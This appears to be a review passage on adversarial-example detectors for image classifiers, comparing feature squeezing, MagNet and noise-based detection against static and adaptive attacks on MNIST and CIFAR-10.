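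The means don't prove that this happens at every threshold. If most ordinary images scored almost zero and a few scored close to 2, a threshold of 0.1 might catch many of the adversarial images and flag fewer of the ordinary ones. But usable thresholds are much higher. The team kept only adversarial images that scored below 0.3076, so a threshold at or above that value catches none of them. In Xu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, holding false positives to 5% required a threshold of 1.13 for the median filter and 1.78 for 3-bit rounding, and taking the larger of the two scores can only raise the joint threshold. In their earlier note, a threshold of 0.7423 for the median filter still flagged a fifth of ordinary images. The classifiers differed, so these thresholds don't transfer exactly, but they are all far above 0.3076.

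Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem either, because an informed attacker can target the new value. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) observed in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* that, with enough gradient computations, an attacker can make adversarial images look "more benign" than natural ones.

### The authors' reply

Xu and colleagues responded in the final version of their paper, using code the Berkeley team had shared to attack the detector that had caught 98.15% of static attacks on MNIST. They kept the attack's settings, apart from the threshold it aimed for, and added two targeted goals.

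The defence had changed in three ways since the Berkeley test. The classifier was a more accurate seven-layer network. The score no longer included a comparison between the two filtered copies, which should have made the detector slightly easier to pass. Most importantly, the threshold had fallen from 0.3076 to 0.0029. The old value came from the first version of the work, where it best separated ordinary digits from FGSM images using only the 1-bit filter. Under the new threshold, an image passes only if filtering moves no more than about 0.15% of the probability between classes. The Berkeley team's MNIST images had a mean score of 0.209, about seventy times the new threshold.

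These are the attacker's success rates in the reply:

| Goal | No limit on changes | Changes clipped to 0.3 | Random cutoff, no limit | Random cutoff, attacker allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 68% | 1% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| Next class | 44% | 0% | 16.2% | 34.5% |
| Least likely class | 24% | 0% | 7.6% | 28.5% |

Xu and colleagues attributed the drop from 100% to 68% to the new classifier and the lower threshold. They changed both at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. They also noted that the attack took about 20 seconds per digit, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary Carlini-Wagner L2 attack.

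They objected mainly that the attack had no limit on distortion. The largest pixel change in each successful image averaged between 0.79 and 0.89, depending on the attack's goal. So they clipped the alterations, reducing any pixel change above a given limit to that limit. At 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the attack almost never worked. In their conference talk, Xu and colleagues concluded that feature squeezing gives the defender an advantage in the arms race.

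### A random cutoff

The last two columns of the table show results for a countermeasure in which Xu and colleagues drew the 1-bit filter's cutoff at random from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.0625. An attacker who knows the cutoff can leave pixels just on the side of it that helps the attack, but the attack may fail if the cutoff moves. With the random cutoff and no limit on the changes, success rates averaged over ten runs fell to between 7.6% and 17.0%.

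They then tested an attacker who expects the randomness and looks for images that pass at all three cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. About 89% of the random draws fall within that range. This attacker regained much of the success lost to the randomness, but the images were more distorted. The mean L2 rose from 2.80 to 3.63 for untargeted images, from 4.14 to 5.48 for the next class, and from 4.67 to 5.76 for the least likely class. The designers reported that many of the resulting digits were unrecognisable or looked suspicious.

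For the least likely class, the attacker succeeded more often against the random detector (28.5%) than the original attack had against the fixed one (24%). Images built to pass at all three cutoffs should also mostly pass the fixed detector's cutoff of 0.5. The 24% therefore understated what an informed attacker could achieve, even leaving aside the question of limits.

### What the clipping test leaves open

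The attack that Xu and colleagues clipped was designed to keep the L2 distortion small, so it could change a few pixels a great deal, and it did. Clipping such an image to 0.3 after the search removes more than half of its largest changes, and the attack can no longer compensate elsewhere. An attacker limited to 0.3 would search within that limit from the start, as BIM and PGD do.

In the feature squeezing paper's static tests, BIM changed MNIST pixels by at most 0.302 and ignored the detector, which flagged 97.9% of its successful images. The detector missed one of about 47 successful images, which gives BIM a success rate of roughly 2% over all the images attacked, compared with 1% for the clipped attack. A single image on each side is weak evidence, but an attacker who knows about the detector can always use BIM, so the best informed attack at this limit must be at least as strong as BIM,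 and the 1% applies only to one unsuitable attack.

On MNIST, the designers may still have been largely right. Most pixels in a digit are too far from the cutoff for a change of 0.3 to flip them, so an attacker who stays within that limit can alter the 1-bit copy only through the intermediate grey pixels, mostly at the edges of strokes. Such changes are sometimes enough, since 13 of the 100 BIM images were still misclassified after rounding. A search designed for the limit would probably succeed more than 1% of the time but might still fail on most digits.

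The limit also seems inconsistent with the rest of the evaluation. Six of the ten attacks in the MNIST detection tests made changes far above 0.3. The largest pixel change averaged 0.656 or 0.734 for the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, depending on the target, and about 1.0 for the L0 version and JSMA. Xu and colleagues counted those images as adversarial examples when the detector caught them, so it is hard to see why similar images that evade the detector should not count.

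The reply contains no new evidence on colour images. Xu and colleagues didn't run the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet because they had no version of the non-local means filter that worked with the attack's software. They correctly noted that the Berkeley team had tested only rounding and median smoothing on CIFAR-10. But in the static tests, adding the other squeezers to median smoothing had raised detection on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point. Colour images also lack most of the protection that rounding gives on MNIST, because at 5 bits the levels are only 0.032 apart and a change of that size moves almost any colour value to another level.

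Yu and colleagues later ran the kind of test that the reply lacked, using ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-101 classifier. Their attacker knew the detector fully, aimed for a chosen wrong class, and could change each pixel value only within a fixed limit. Earlier detectors, of which they described feature squeezing as a representative example, caught almost none of the adversarial images. The false positive rate was 20%, four times what Xu and colleagues had aimed for, which should have made detection easier. The result also supports a prediction in the published version of *Adversarial Example Defenses* that larger datasets would be easier to attack than MNIST and CIFAR-10.

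*Adaptive and Diverse Techniques for Generating Adversarial Examples* (He, 2018), a doctoral thesis completed after the reply, repeated the conclusion that an informed attacker can evade feature squeezing. The evidence supports this conclusion for colour images, but neither side ran the test that would settle it for handwritten digits with changes of at most 0.3.

### Stronger attacks that ignore the detector

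Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, asked whether an attacker needs to know about the detector. They used the same pre-trained classifiers, squeezers and thresholds as Xu and colleagues, with 100 random images from each dataset. They changed only each attack's strength setting, raising it from the value used in the original static tests, and added no term for the detector's score. For Carlini-Wagner and the elastic-net attack EAD, the strength setting was the confidence κ, which started at 10. For BIM, which they called I-FGSM, it was the limit on the change per pixel, which started at 0.3 on MNIST and 0.008 on CIFAR-10.

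An attack succeeded if the classifier mislabelled the image and the detector did not flag it. The table shows some of the untargeted results, with average distortions.

| Dataset | Attack | κ | Success | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner L2 | 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 0.57 |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner L2 | 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 0.83 |
| MNIST | EAD | 10 | 24% | 2.29 | 0.88 |
| MNIST | EAD | 30 | 95% | 3.26 | 0.96 |
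| MNIST | BIM | – | 100% | 10.17 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner L2 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner L2 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD | 10 | 46% | 0.38 | 0.079 |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD | 50 | 94% | 1.55 | 0.206 |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | – | 100% | 1.83 | 0.070 |

On CIFAR-10, targeted attacks needed more strength, but at high enough settings they also succeeded on every image. With the least likely class as the target, Carlini-Wagner's success rate rose from 0% at κ = 10 to 94% at κ = 50 and 100% at κ = 70. On MNIST, targeted BIM peaked at 78% for the next class and 67% for the least likely class, but Carlini-Wagner at κ = 40 succeeded more often with a target (97% and 100%) than without one.

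Because the MNIST classifier and threshold were the same as in the reply, the two sets of results can be put side by side. EAD at κ = 20 did better than the informed attack for all three goals, and with slightly less L2 distortion:

| Goal on MNIST | Informed attack in the reply | Mean L2 | EAD at κ = 20, detector ignored | Mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 68% | 2.80 | 80% | 2.77 |
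| Next class | 44% | 4.14 | 65% | 3.75 |
| Least likely class | 24% | 4.67 | 78% | 4.12 |

Differences between the image samples are unlikely to explain the 54-percentage-point gap in the last row. Xu and colleagues had used the Berkeley team's attack with settings chosen for an older classifier and a threshold a hundred times higher. An off-the-shelf attack with one number changed was stronger than that version. Their unclipped success rates are better read as a minimum for an informed attacker than as an estimate of the detector's strength.

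Sharma and Chen's MNIST results don't affect the argument about the limit of 0.3, because every successful attack changed at least some pixels by much more than that. At κ = 30, EAD's changes added up to the equivalent of switching about 20 of the 784 pixels fully between black and white. The digits stay readable, but the specks are easy to see. Sharma and Chen acknowledged that BIM's successful MNIST images were visibly damaged.

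The case is stronger on CIFAR-10, where every untargeted BIM image got past the detector. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.070, or about 18 steps out of 255, which is nearly nine times the change in the original static test. Sharma and Chen described the visual distortion as minimal, based on sample images rather than a test with human viewers. Xu and colleagues had already responded to the idea of stronger attacks, which they found in earlier work by Osadchy and colleagues, by saying that larger changes may make images unrecognisable. That response fits some of the MNIST results much better than the CIFAR-10 results.

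### Why confident mistakes pass

Raising κ is so effective because of how the score is calculated. Suppose the classifier assigns nearly all its probability to the wrong class on the altered image. The score is then twice the probability that the wrong class loses when the filter is applied. To avoid detection at the MNIST threshold of 0.0029, the wrong class must keep a probability of at least 99.855%. If only one other class has a significant probability, the wrong class's logit must stay about 6.5 above that class's logit. An image made at κ = 40 starts with a lead of at least 40, so the filter can remove more than four-fifths of that lead without the image being detected.

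On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 1.1402, so an adversarial image passes if the wrong class keeps at least 43% of the probability after filtering. Another class can have up to 57%, so the image can pass even if the filtered copy gets a different label.

The static detection rates of 98.15% and 84.53% therefore depended heavily on attack strength. Xu and colleagues had tested Carlini-Wagner only as a targeted attack, with κ = 10. Whether the attack was targeted also mattered. On CIFAR-10 at the same κ, none of Sharma and Chen's targeted Carlini-Wagner images evaded the detector, but 32% of their untargeted ones did.

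## MagNet: detection and repair with autoencoders

MagNet replaces the fixed filters of feature squeezing with small neural networks trained to reproduce ordinary images. Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen presented it at the ACM CCS security conference in 2017. It uses these networks to flag suspicious images and to repair the rest before they reach the classifier. Like feature squeezing, it leaves the classifier unchanged and needs no adversarial images for training. Only one of its two kinds of detector compares predictions, and Meng and Chen used that kind on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. MagNet's best results are on MNIST, so they are not evidence for or against comparing predictions.

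### A surface of ordinary images

An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, and almost every combination of them looks like static. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant, stroke thickness and the shape of a loop. Based on this idea, Meng and Chen assumed that ordinary images lie on a thin surface, which they called a manifold, and that adversarial images lie off it.

On this view, a classifier can go wrong in two ways. It may label an image far from the surface, such as a picture with no digit in it, as a digit because it has no option to reject the input. It may also misclassify an image just off the surface because its training did not prepare it for such images. MagNet's detectors are meant to reject the distant images, and its reformer is meant to move the near ones back onto the surface. The name comes from the way a magnet pulls in nearby iron particles but cannot move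 distant ones.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested the assumption on images for which they knew the surface exactly. They generated pictures of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them, so every ordinary image corresponded to a known font and transformation. They made 4,377 adversarial examples, with changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, and searched for the closest point on the surface to each one. That point was almost always the original picture. The adversarial images had left the surface at nearly a right angle, and their distance from it was about equal to the size of the alteration. A cruder test on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, gave the same result.

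This supports the assumption for ordinary attacks but suggests a limit for any detector that measures distance from the surface. A tiny alteration produces a tiny distance, which the detector must distinguish from its own network's errors on ordinary images.

Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on or near the surface, though these were much harder to produce. One was a handwritten 8 with its tail removed, which a person would still read as an 8. MagNet's method provides no basis for flagging or repairing such an image. Meng and Chen excluded naturally occurring images from their definition of an adversarial example because they considered mistakes on them ordinary test errors and thought an attacker would need a lot of labelled data to find misclassified ones. But Stutz and colleagues found theirs with a gradient search, which takes less effort than that argument suggests.

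### Measuring how badly an image is reproduced

An autoencoder consists of an encoder e, which turns an image into an internal representation, and a decoder d, which turns the representation back into an image:

ae(x) = d(e(x))

The operator trains it on ordinary images to make the squared difference between x and ae(x) as small as possible. If a new image resembles the training images, the network should reproduce it well. If not, the error should be larger. The detector therefore measures the reconstruction error

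E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ

and flags x if the error exceeds a threshold. The choice of norm matters because a higher p gives more weight to the worst pixels, while p = 1 counts all errors in proportion to their size. Meng and Chen used one detector with the L1 norm and another with the L2 norm on MNIST, and a single L1 detector on CIFAR-10. They set each threshold on ordinary images held back from training, allowing a false positive rate of 0.1% per detector on MNIST and 0.5% on CIFAR-10.

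MagNet computes reconstruction error without using the classifier, so this detector belongs with those based on sample statistics. An attacker can't change the error by making the classifier more confident.

The autoencoders are small, with no more than about 310 trainable parameters each, judging from the layer sizes that Meng and Chen give. The CIFAR-10 network does not compress the image, because its middle layers hold as many values as the image does, 3,072. Each output pixel depends only on a 7×7 patch of the input. A network like this can learn how neighbouring pixels usually relate, but it can't hold much information about what an aeroplane looks like. This makes it closer to a trained smoothing filter than to a map of all ordinary images. MagNet may therefore have more in common with feature squeezing than its geometric explanation suggests.

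### Comparing predictions at a higher temperature

Meng and Chen found that an adversarial image could have a small reconstruction error and still get a very different prediction after passing through the autoencoder. Their other kind of detector uses this. It compares f(x) with f(ae(x)), which is the common scheme of prediction inconsistency with the autoencoder as the transformation. It measures the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

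JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Here P is f(x), Q is f(ae(x)), and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i)). The result is 0 when the two predictions are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they assign probability to entirely different classes. Comparing each prediction with the average M keeps the result finite even if one prediction gives a class zero probability.

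The detector ran into trouble with confident predictions. If one logit is far above the others, softmax turns it into a probability very close to 1. The autoencoder may then reduce the lead of the wrong class considerably without any visible effect on the probabilities. Meng and Chen therefore divided the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax:

softmax(l)ᵢ = exp(lᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ/T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, which makes changes in the logits visible again. Suppose only two classes matter and the wrong one leads both before and after reconstruction:

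| Lead of the wrong class | JSD at T = 1 | JSD at T = 10 | JSD at T = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 20 to 8 | 0.0001 | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| Falls from 100 to 70 | practically 0 | 0.0002 | 0.007 |

The label stays the same in both rows, but a suitable temperature reveals the change. T = 10 works better for the moderately confident mistake and T = 40 for the extremely confident one. Meng and Chen observed the same pattern in their experiments and used one detector at each of these temperatures on CIFAR-10. They allowed a false positive rate of 1% for the divergence detectors.

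Feature squeezing does not use a temperature to correct for confident mistakes. A temperature makes these mistakes easier to detect, but it also magnifies the changes that reconstruction causes in the predictions for ordinary images, so the threshold must also rise.

### The reformer

If no detector flags an image, MagNet classifies the reconstruction instead of the original, so its final answer is the class with the highest score in f(ae(x)). In this role, the autoencoder is called the reformer. It should leave the classification of ordinary images unchanged and move adversarial images close enough to ordinary ones for the classifier to classify them correctly.

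Meng and Chen also considered a simpler reformer that adds random noise to the image. They preferred the autoencoder because noise alters every image blindly, whereas a trained autoencoder should barely change ordinary images. They showed its effect on images altered by the L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Before reforming, the differences from the originals looked like patternless noise. Afterwards, the remaining differences followed the objects' outlines, so the autoencoder had replaced the attacker's alteration with its own slight blurring of the edges.

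MagNet classifies the reformer's repaired copy of an image, whereas a feature-squeezing system keeps the prediction on the original and uses the filtered copy only as a check. An altered image that fools the unprotected classifier is therefore harmless if the reformer undoes the alteration, so Meng and Chen counted an altered image as handled if MagNet either flagged it or classified it correctly.

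### Results against static attackers

Meng and Chen tested MagNet on untargeted attacks by an attacker who knew the classifier but not the defence. The table shows the share of altered images that the classifier labelled correctly on its own and the share that MagNet handled. "Limit" is the maximum distortion in the stated norm.

| Attack | MNIST limit | No defence | MagNet | CIFAR-10 limit | No defence | MagNet |
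|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L-infinity | 0.005 | 96.8% | 100.0% | 0.025 | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| FGSM, L-infinity | 0.010 | 91.1% | 100.0% | 0.050 | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| BIM, L-infinity | 0.005 | 95.2% | 100.0% | 0.010 | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| BIM, L-infinity | 0.010 | 72.0% | 100.0% | 0.025 | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| BIM, L2 | 0.5 | 86.7% | 99.2% | 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| BIM, L2 | 1.0 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.50 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
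| DeepFool | – | 19.1% | 99.4% | – | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | – | 0.0% | 99.5% | – | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | – | 0.0% | 99.8% | – | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | – | 0.0% | 92.0% | – | 0.0% | 77.5% |

MagNet handled between 92.0% and 100% of the altered images on MNIST and between 76.3% and 100% on CIFAR-10. But on MNIST, only DeepFool and the three Carlini-Wagner attacks were strong enough to test it much. Of the other six attacks, the four with an L-infinity limit changed each pixel by at most 0.005 or 0.010, far below the usual 0.3. With the weaker version of FGSM, the undefended classifier misclassified only 3.2% of the 1,000 test images.

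The CIFAR-10 attacks were much stronger, and MagNet let more of them through. BIM with an L2 limit of 0.25 fooled the undefended classifier on 81.6% of the images, and 23.7% of all the images also got past MagNet, or up to 29% of the successful attacks. Doubling the limit to 0.50 made the attack less successful against MagNet, and the L-infinity version shows the same effect. Larger alterations fool the classifier more reliably, but they are also easier to detect.

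MagNet barely reduced accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits, from 99.4% to 99.1%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 86.8%, with flagged images counted as errors. That is about 40% more errors, though Meng and Chen called the reduction small. The three CIFAR-10 detectors together were allowed to flag at most 2.5% of clean images, so if they stayed within that limit on the test images, the reformer must have caused at least a third of the loss.

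### The dip at medium confidence

MagNet's reformer and detectors work best against attacks at different confidence levels. When a Carlini-Wagner attack uses a low confidence setting κ, the small change made by the reformer is usually enough to undo it. At a high setting, the reformer can't undo the attack, but the attack alters the image so much that the detectors flag it. At intermediate settings, the attack's alteration is too strong for the reformer to undo and still too faint for the detectors to flag.

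Meng and Chen called this dip in their CIFAR-10 results a window of opportunity for the attacker. They reported that MagNet still handled more than 80% of the images at every setting they tried, from 0 to 100. On MNIST the figure stayed above 99%, and they saw no dip.

Other researchers found a much deeper one. Hsu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information*, trained their own copy of MagNet with the published settings and attacked 1,000 images from each dataset with the untargeted Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. These are the shares that their copy handled:

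| κ | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 80.1% |
| 10 | 91.5% | 50.3% |
| 20 | 91.4% | 48.0% |
| 30 | 96.2% | 62.9% |
| 40 | 98.5% | 72.3% |
| 60 | – | 89.6% |
| 80 | – | 97.3% |

At κ = 20, more than half of the CIFAR-10 images got past MagNet, although the attacker took no account of it. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, by a largely overlapping team, reports a failure to reproduce MagNet's published results even with the training settings its designers had provided. The team's CIFAR-10 classifier was less accurate on ordinary images than the original (86.9% instead of 90.6%), which may explain part of the gap. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points may also differ in quality. An operator who follows the published description therefore can't count on getting the level of protection that was reported.

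The dip is a serious weakness because the attacker chooses κ. Averaging results from a few settings would hide it, since MagNet handles nearly all attacks at high κ. The lowest point of the curve is a better measure of MagNet's protection than the average.

### MagNet and feature squeezing on the same images

*Feature Squeezing* tested MagNet's detectors on the paper's own classifiers and attacks. It adjusted feature squeezing's thresholds to match MagNet's false positive rates, 0.40% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10. The comparison left out MagNet's reformer, so the reported rates measure detection alone.

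| | MNIST, successful attacks | MNIST, all attacks | CIFAR-10, successful attacks | CIFAR-10, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 78.75% | 69.08% | 61.88% | 60.87% |
| MagNet's detectors | 95.61% | 91.77% | 50.46% | 50.36% |

MagNet did clearly better on MNIST and worse on CIFAR-10. The false positive rates correspond to about two ordinary images on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10, so they are only roughly matched, but MagNet's lead on MNIST is too large for that to matter much. The testers had an interest in MagNet doing worse, which makes their MNIST result more convincing than their CIFAR-10 result.

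MagNet has no divergence detector on MNIST, so the comparison there was between reconstruction error and prediction inconsistency. Reconstruction error had an advantage because most of the attacks changed some pixels by far more than 0.3, and a network trained on clean digits reproduces such images badly. Attacks on CIFAR-10 need much smaller changes.

Aldahdooh and colleagues tested the reconstruction-error detectors alone, without the divergence detectors or the reformer, and their results show how much depends on the size of the alteration. The averages for successful static attacks were:

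| Dataset | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.7% | 0.2% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 40.4% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.1% | 0.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.2% | 0.9% |

On Tiny-ImageNet the detectors flagged adversarial images hardly more often than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 they caught 3.1% of FGSM examples when each pixel value could change by up to 16 steps out of 255, and all of them when the limit was 32. Even on MNIST they missed most of the faintest alterations, catching 5% of the examples from one PGD attack with an L1 limit and 11% from another with an L2 limit. Aldahdooh and colleagues explained that the autoencoder's error on a faintly altered image is no larger than on clean images, and added that the reformer may still repair such images. The reformer works at low confidence but less well in the middle range, where the dip occurs.

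MagNet and feature squeezing tend to miss different attacks. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* reports that MagNet did poorly against the Carlini-Wagner and elastic-net attacks and better against FGSM and PGD, the reverse of its finding for feature squeezing. Kaul and colleagues got a similar result on CIFAR-10, where their copy of MagNet distinguished adversarial from ordinary images with 81.0% accuracy for PGD and only 56.7% for Carlini-Wagner. However, its accuracy was 44.7% for FGSM, which doesn't fit the pattern, and 44.4% for Square, an attack that uses only the classifier's outputs. MagNet and feature squeezing probably differ because attacks that minimise distortion, which squeezing disrupts best, leave little reconstruction error, while FGSM and PGD leave more if their distortion limit is large enough.

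### Eight autoencoders and a figure of 80%

Meng and Chen did not expect MagNet to withstand an attacker who knew all its parameters. Such an attacker can attack the reformer and the classifier together as one larger network. When Meng and Chen tried this, every adversarial image fooled the system. They argued that any imperfect classifier will have some adversarial images, so the realistic aim is to make them hard to find.

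They took their inspiration from cryptography, where the method can be public as long as the key is secret. The defender trains many autoencoders and picks one at random for each session or even each image. A grey-box attacker can't tell which one is in use. To keep the autoencoders from becoming too alike, Meng and Chen trained n of them together with the loss

L(x) = Σᵢ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), ā(x))

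where MSE is the mean squared error and ā(x) is the average of the n reconstructions. The first sum rewards faithful copies, and the second, weighted by α, rewards autoencoders that differ from the average. They used eight autoencoders and α = 0.2.

In the CIFAR-10 test, the attacker prepared images against one of the eight autoencoders, and the defender used either a specified autoencoder or a random one. The system classified 0.0% to 0.1% of the images correctly when both sides used the same autoencoder, and 90.5% to 94.1% when they used different ones. When the defender's autoencoder was chosen at random, the system classified 80.3% to 81.7% correctly, which Meng and Chen summarised as an improvement from 0 to 80%.

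The 80% figure follows almost entirely from the number of autoencoders. With eight, the defender picks a different one from the attacker seven times out of eight, and the average accuracy over all mismatched pairs is 92.6%. Seven-eighths of 92.6% is 81.0%, close to the 81.1% average of the measured results. The same calculation gives 46% with two autoencoders and 92% with a hundred. The 80% therefore reflects the chance of a mismatch and the assumption that the attacker prepares for only one autoencoder.

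A grey-box attacker could try to fool every autoencoder in the collection at once. Meng and Chen knew this but assumed it would be too difficult, and they did not test an attacker who tried. Drawing a new autoencoder for each image also has a drawback if the attacker can send the same image repeatedly. An image that fools just one of the eight autoencoders has a 74% chance of being passed to that one within ten attempts.

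The experiment was easier for the defence in another way. The available attack could handle only one network at a time, so Meng and Chen removed the detectors and tested the reformer alone. They kept the attack's confidence at 0 because they thought it unfair to use confident attacks on a system without the detectors meant to stop them. At this setting, the reformer works best and adversarial examples are least likely to transfer between models. They did not test the middle range of confidence, where MagNet is weakest even against a static attacker.

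### An attacker with autoencoders of their own

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, ran the missing test within a few months. Their grey-box attacker trained 32 autoencoders, looked for images that fooled the system with all of them, and then submitted those images to a defender who had 16 different ones. With the detectors back in place, an attack succeeded only if the image passed them and, after the reformer repaired it, was classified as a specific wrong class they had chosen at random beforehand.

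| Dataset | Defence | Success | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

The distortions are averages over the first 1,000 test images. MagNet increased the attack's distortion by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a distortion of 0.45 changes each colour value by about 0.008, or two steps out of 255, so the altered photographs still look normal. Carlini and Wagner did not tune their search and expected a better one to need less distortion.

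Keeping the parameters secret gave almost no protection because autoencoders trained in the same way on the same kind of images make similar repairs. An image that fools 32 of them probably exploits a weakness they share with the defender's networks, rather than a peculiarity of one network. Meng and Chen correctly measured a low transfer rate between individual pairs, but that rate was a poor guide to how well an image prepared for many autoencoders at once would transfer. The paper that broke MagNet also broke APE-GAN, a similar defence with a different kind of repair network.

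Feature squeezing seems to have increased the distortion an attack needs by more than MagNet did. The informed attack by He and colleagues needed about 3.4 times as much L2 distortion on MNIST as an attack on the bare classifier, and 2.8 times as much on CIFAR-10. However, the classifiers differed, and that attack accepted any wrong class. Rounding also hampered its search, whereas MagNet's operations are all smooth, so an attacker can follow the gradient through the whole system. MagNet's smaller increase in distortion may therefore be the more accurate measurement.

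Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone who claims security against a grey-box attacker should test the defence with images made on a copy of it. Images made on an undefended classifier are too weak a test. The general weakness persists in newer uses of reconstruction error. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) found that altered images which mislead one detector of AI-generated pictures also tend to mislead others based on the same principle.

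### Static attacks that already got through

After Carlini and Wagner's result, MagNet still appeared to protect against attackers who did not know about it. Lu and colleagues showed in 2018 that this protection depended on how the attacker measured distortion. They generated adversarial images against the undefended classifier using two attacks, the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and EAD, whose L1 penalty concentrates the changes in fewer pixels. The table gives each attack's highest success rate across the settings they tried, where the success rate is the share of images that MagNet failed to handle.

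| Dataset | Attack | κ | Success | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner L2 | 15 | 10% | 1.48 |
| MNIST | EAD | 15 | 90.2% | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner L2 | 20 | 52% | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD | 15 | 79.8% | 0.81 |

The EAD images had more L2 distortion, but on MNIST this is unlikely to explain the difference. Lu and colleagues also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack at confidence settings up to 40, which increases its distortion, and its success rate never exceeded 10% because the detectors caught the stronger images. The placement of the alteration seems to matter as well as its size. On CIFAR-10, the EAD images had less L1 distortion than the Carlini-Wagner images, 2.88 against 3.68.

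Both attacks work best at settings in the dip. With EAD, the dip was so deep on MNIST that MagNet handled only about one image in ten at κ = 15. Hsu and colleagues found that MagNet still handled only 33.1% of the EAD images at κ = 40, compared with 98.5% of the Carlini-Wagner images.

Lu and colleagues then tried to strengthen MagNet, partly on Meng's advice. They enlarged the autoencoders from 3 filters per layer to 256, added the two divergence detectors to the MNIST version, and tried both changes together. These are the results on MNIST:

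| Version of MagNet | Best EAD success | Accuracy on ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.2% | 99.13% |
| With divergence detectors | 55.6% | 97.75% |
| With larger autoencoders | 94.3% | 99.24% |
| With both | 66.3% | 97.55% |

Larger autoencoders helped against the Carlini-Wagner attack but made EAD slightly more successful. Training the autoencoders to minimise the L1 error instead of the squared error didn't stop EAD either. Adding the divergence detectors was the only change that helped much. This is the clearest evidence from MagNet that comparing predictions catches images that reconstruction error misses. The detectors lowered accuracy on ordinary digits by about 1.4 percentage points, nearly five times as much as the original MagNet did.

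Hsu and colleagues got a similar improvement with another detector, which estimates how much information the predictions before and after an autoencoder share. On MNIST it raised the share of EAD images handled at κ = 10 from 11.7% to 44.0%. On CIFAR-10 it added at most 3.8 percentage points to any result. Hsu and colleagues suspected that their image generator, which the estimate relies on, was worse at producing colour pictures. Another likely reason is that the CIFAR-10 version of MagNet already included divergence detectors, which also compare predictions, and nearly four-fifths of the EAD images still got through.

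## Detectors of 2018 and 2019 that add noise or transform the image

MagNet's divergence detectors need a trained autoencoder to make the second copy of an image. In 2018 and 2019, several groups made the copy more simply, for example by adding random noise to the image, rotating it a few degrees, or mirroring it. They knew that informed attackers had beaten earlier detectors. Each group tested its own detector against an informed attacker before publishing, but at least two of those tests were much too weak.

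### Noise and the gaps between logits

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, looked at how random noise changes a classifier's logits. Suppose the classifier gives an image x the label y, and let z be any other class. The gap f_z(x) − f_y(x) is negative, because y has the highest logit. Adding noise η shifts the gap by

g(x, η) = [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)]

A positive shift means the noise moved the image towards class z. The detector averages the shift over many random draws of noise. Classifiers confuse some pairs of classes more easily than others, so the detector subtracts the mean shift for that pair on ordinary images and divides by the standard deviation. It flags the image if the result reaches the pair's threshold for at least one class z.

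Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog":

| | Cat | Dog | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits as received | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Average logits with noise | 7 | 9 | 1 |

The gap between cat and dog goes from −6 to −2, a shift of 4, and the gap between bird and dog shifts by 1. If noise shifts each gap by an average of 0.5 on ordinary pictures of dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised shifts are 7 for cat and 1 for bird. The shift for cat exceeds a threshold of 3, so the detector flags the picture and suggests "cat" as the true class.

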